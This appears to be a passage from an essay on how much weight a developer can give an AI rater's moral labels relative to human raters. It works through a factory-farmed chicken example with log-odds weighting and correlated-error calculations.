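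### What each level of evidence could license

The least demanding use is to have the rater advise human raters, who make the final decision. In this role, it mainly needs to notice relevant facts and catch bad arguments. In the factory-farming case, it could tell the human raters how the hens live and point out that farms respond to total demand. The opposite-verdict control shows how easily a system's arguments can sway people toward either answer. The rater should therefore present the best objections to both answers and withhold its verdict until the human raters have recorded theirs.

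The developer could also mix the rater's labels with human ones and give them a reduced weight. If raters' errors are independent, the best weight for a rater that is right with probability p is proportional to ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that people are right 60% of the time, reliable simulated raters 70% and unreliable ones 50%. If four independent passes have raised the chance of reliability to 80%, the rater's expected accuracy is

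0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66

and its label should count as much as 1.6 human labels. If a shared cause has kept the chance at 33%, its expected accuracy is 57%, and its label should count as about two thirds of one. Either way, it will barely affect a set of 100 human labels, 70 of which say that buying the chicken is permissible. Extra copies of the same model would add almost nothing.

More boldly, a developer could let the rater's labels replace human ones, but only on questions where different idealizations agree. As before, people with opposed moral views should write the descriptions, and the developer should rule out near-copies. Suppose a user asks whether it is all right to tell dinner guests that factory-farmed chicken is free-range. An impartial observer and a defender of family traditions would probably both object to the lie, so the developer could use that label. They would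 probably disagree about buying the chicken, so the developer would record no verdict on that question. The model could still learn from labels that reward accurate facts and a fair account of the disagreement.

Overruling humans requires the most evidence. The rater's 1.6 labels could still outweigh a majority of 70 to 30, because people's errors aren't independent either. Most of them eat meat, and few have visited a chicken farm. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, 100 people count as about 9 under the formula for effective votes, and their majority is worth 3.7 votes. With a correlation of 0.3, they count as about 3 people, and the rater's 1.6 labels outweigh their majority, which is worth only 1.3 votes.

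Even in that case, which requires both four independent passes and strongly correlated human errors, the chance that buying the chicken is wrong would be only about 53%. That is a poor basis for training a model to tell millions of people that buying it is wrong. The developer would have a better case for overruling people when their verdict depends on a mistake that anyone can check. For example, if most of the 70 believed that the hens lived outdoors, the developer could correct them and ask again.
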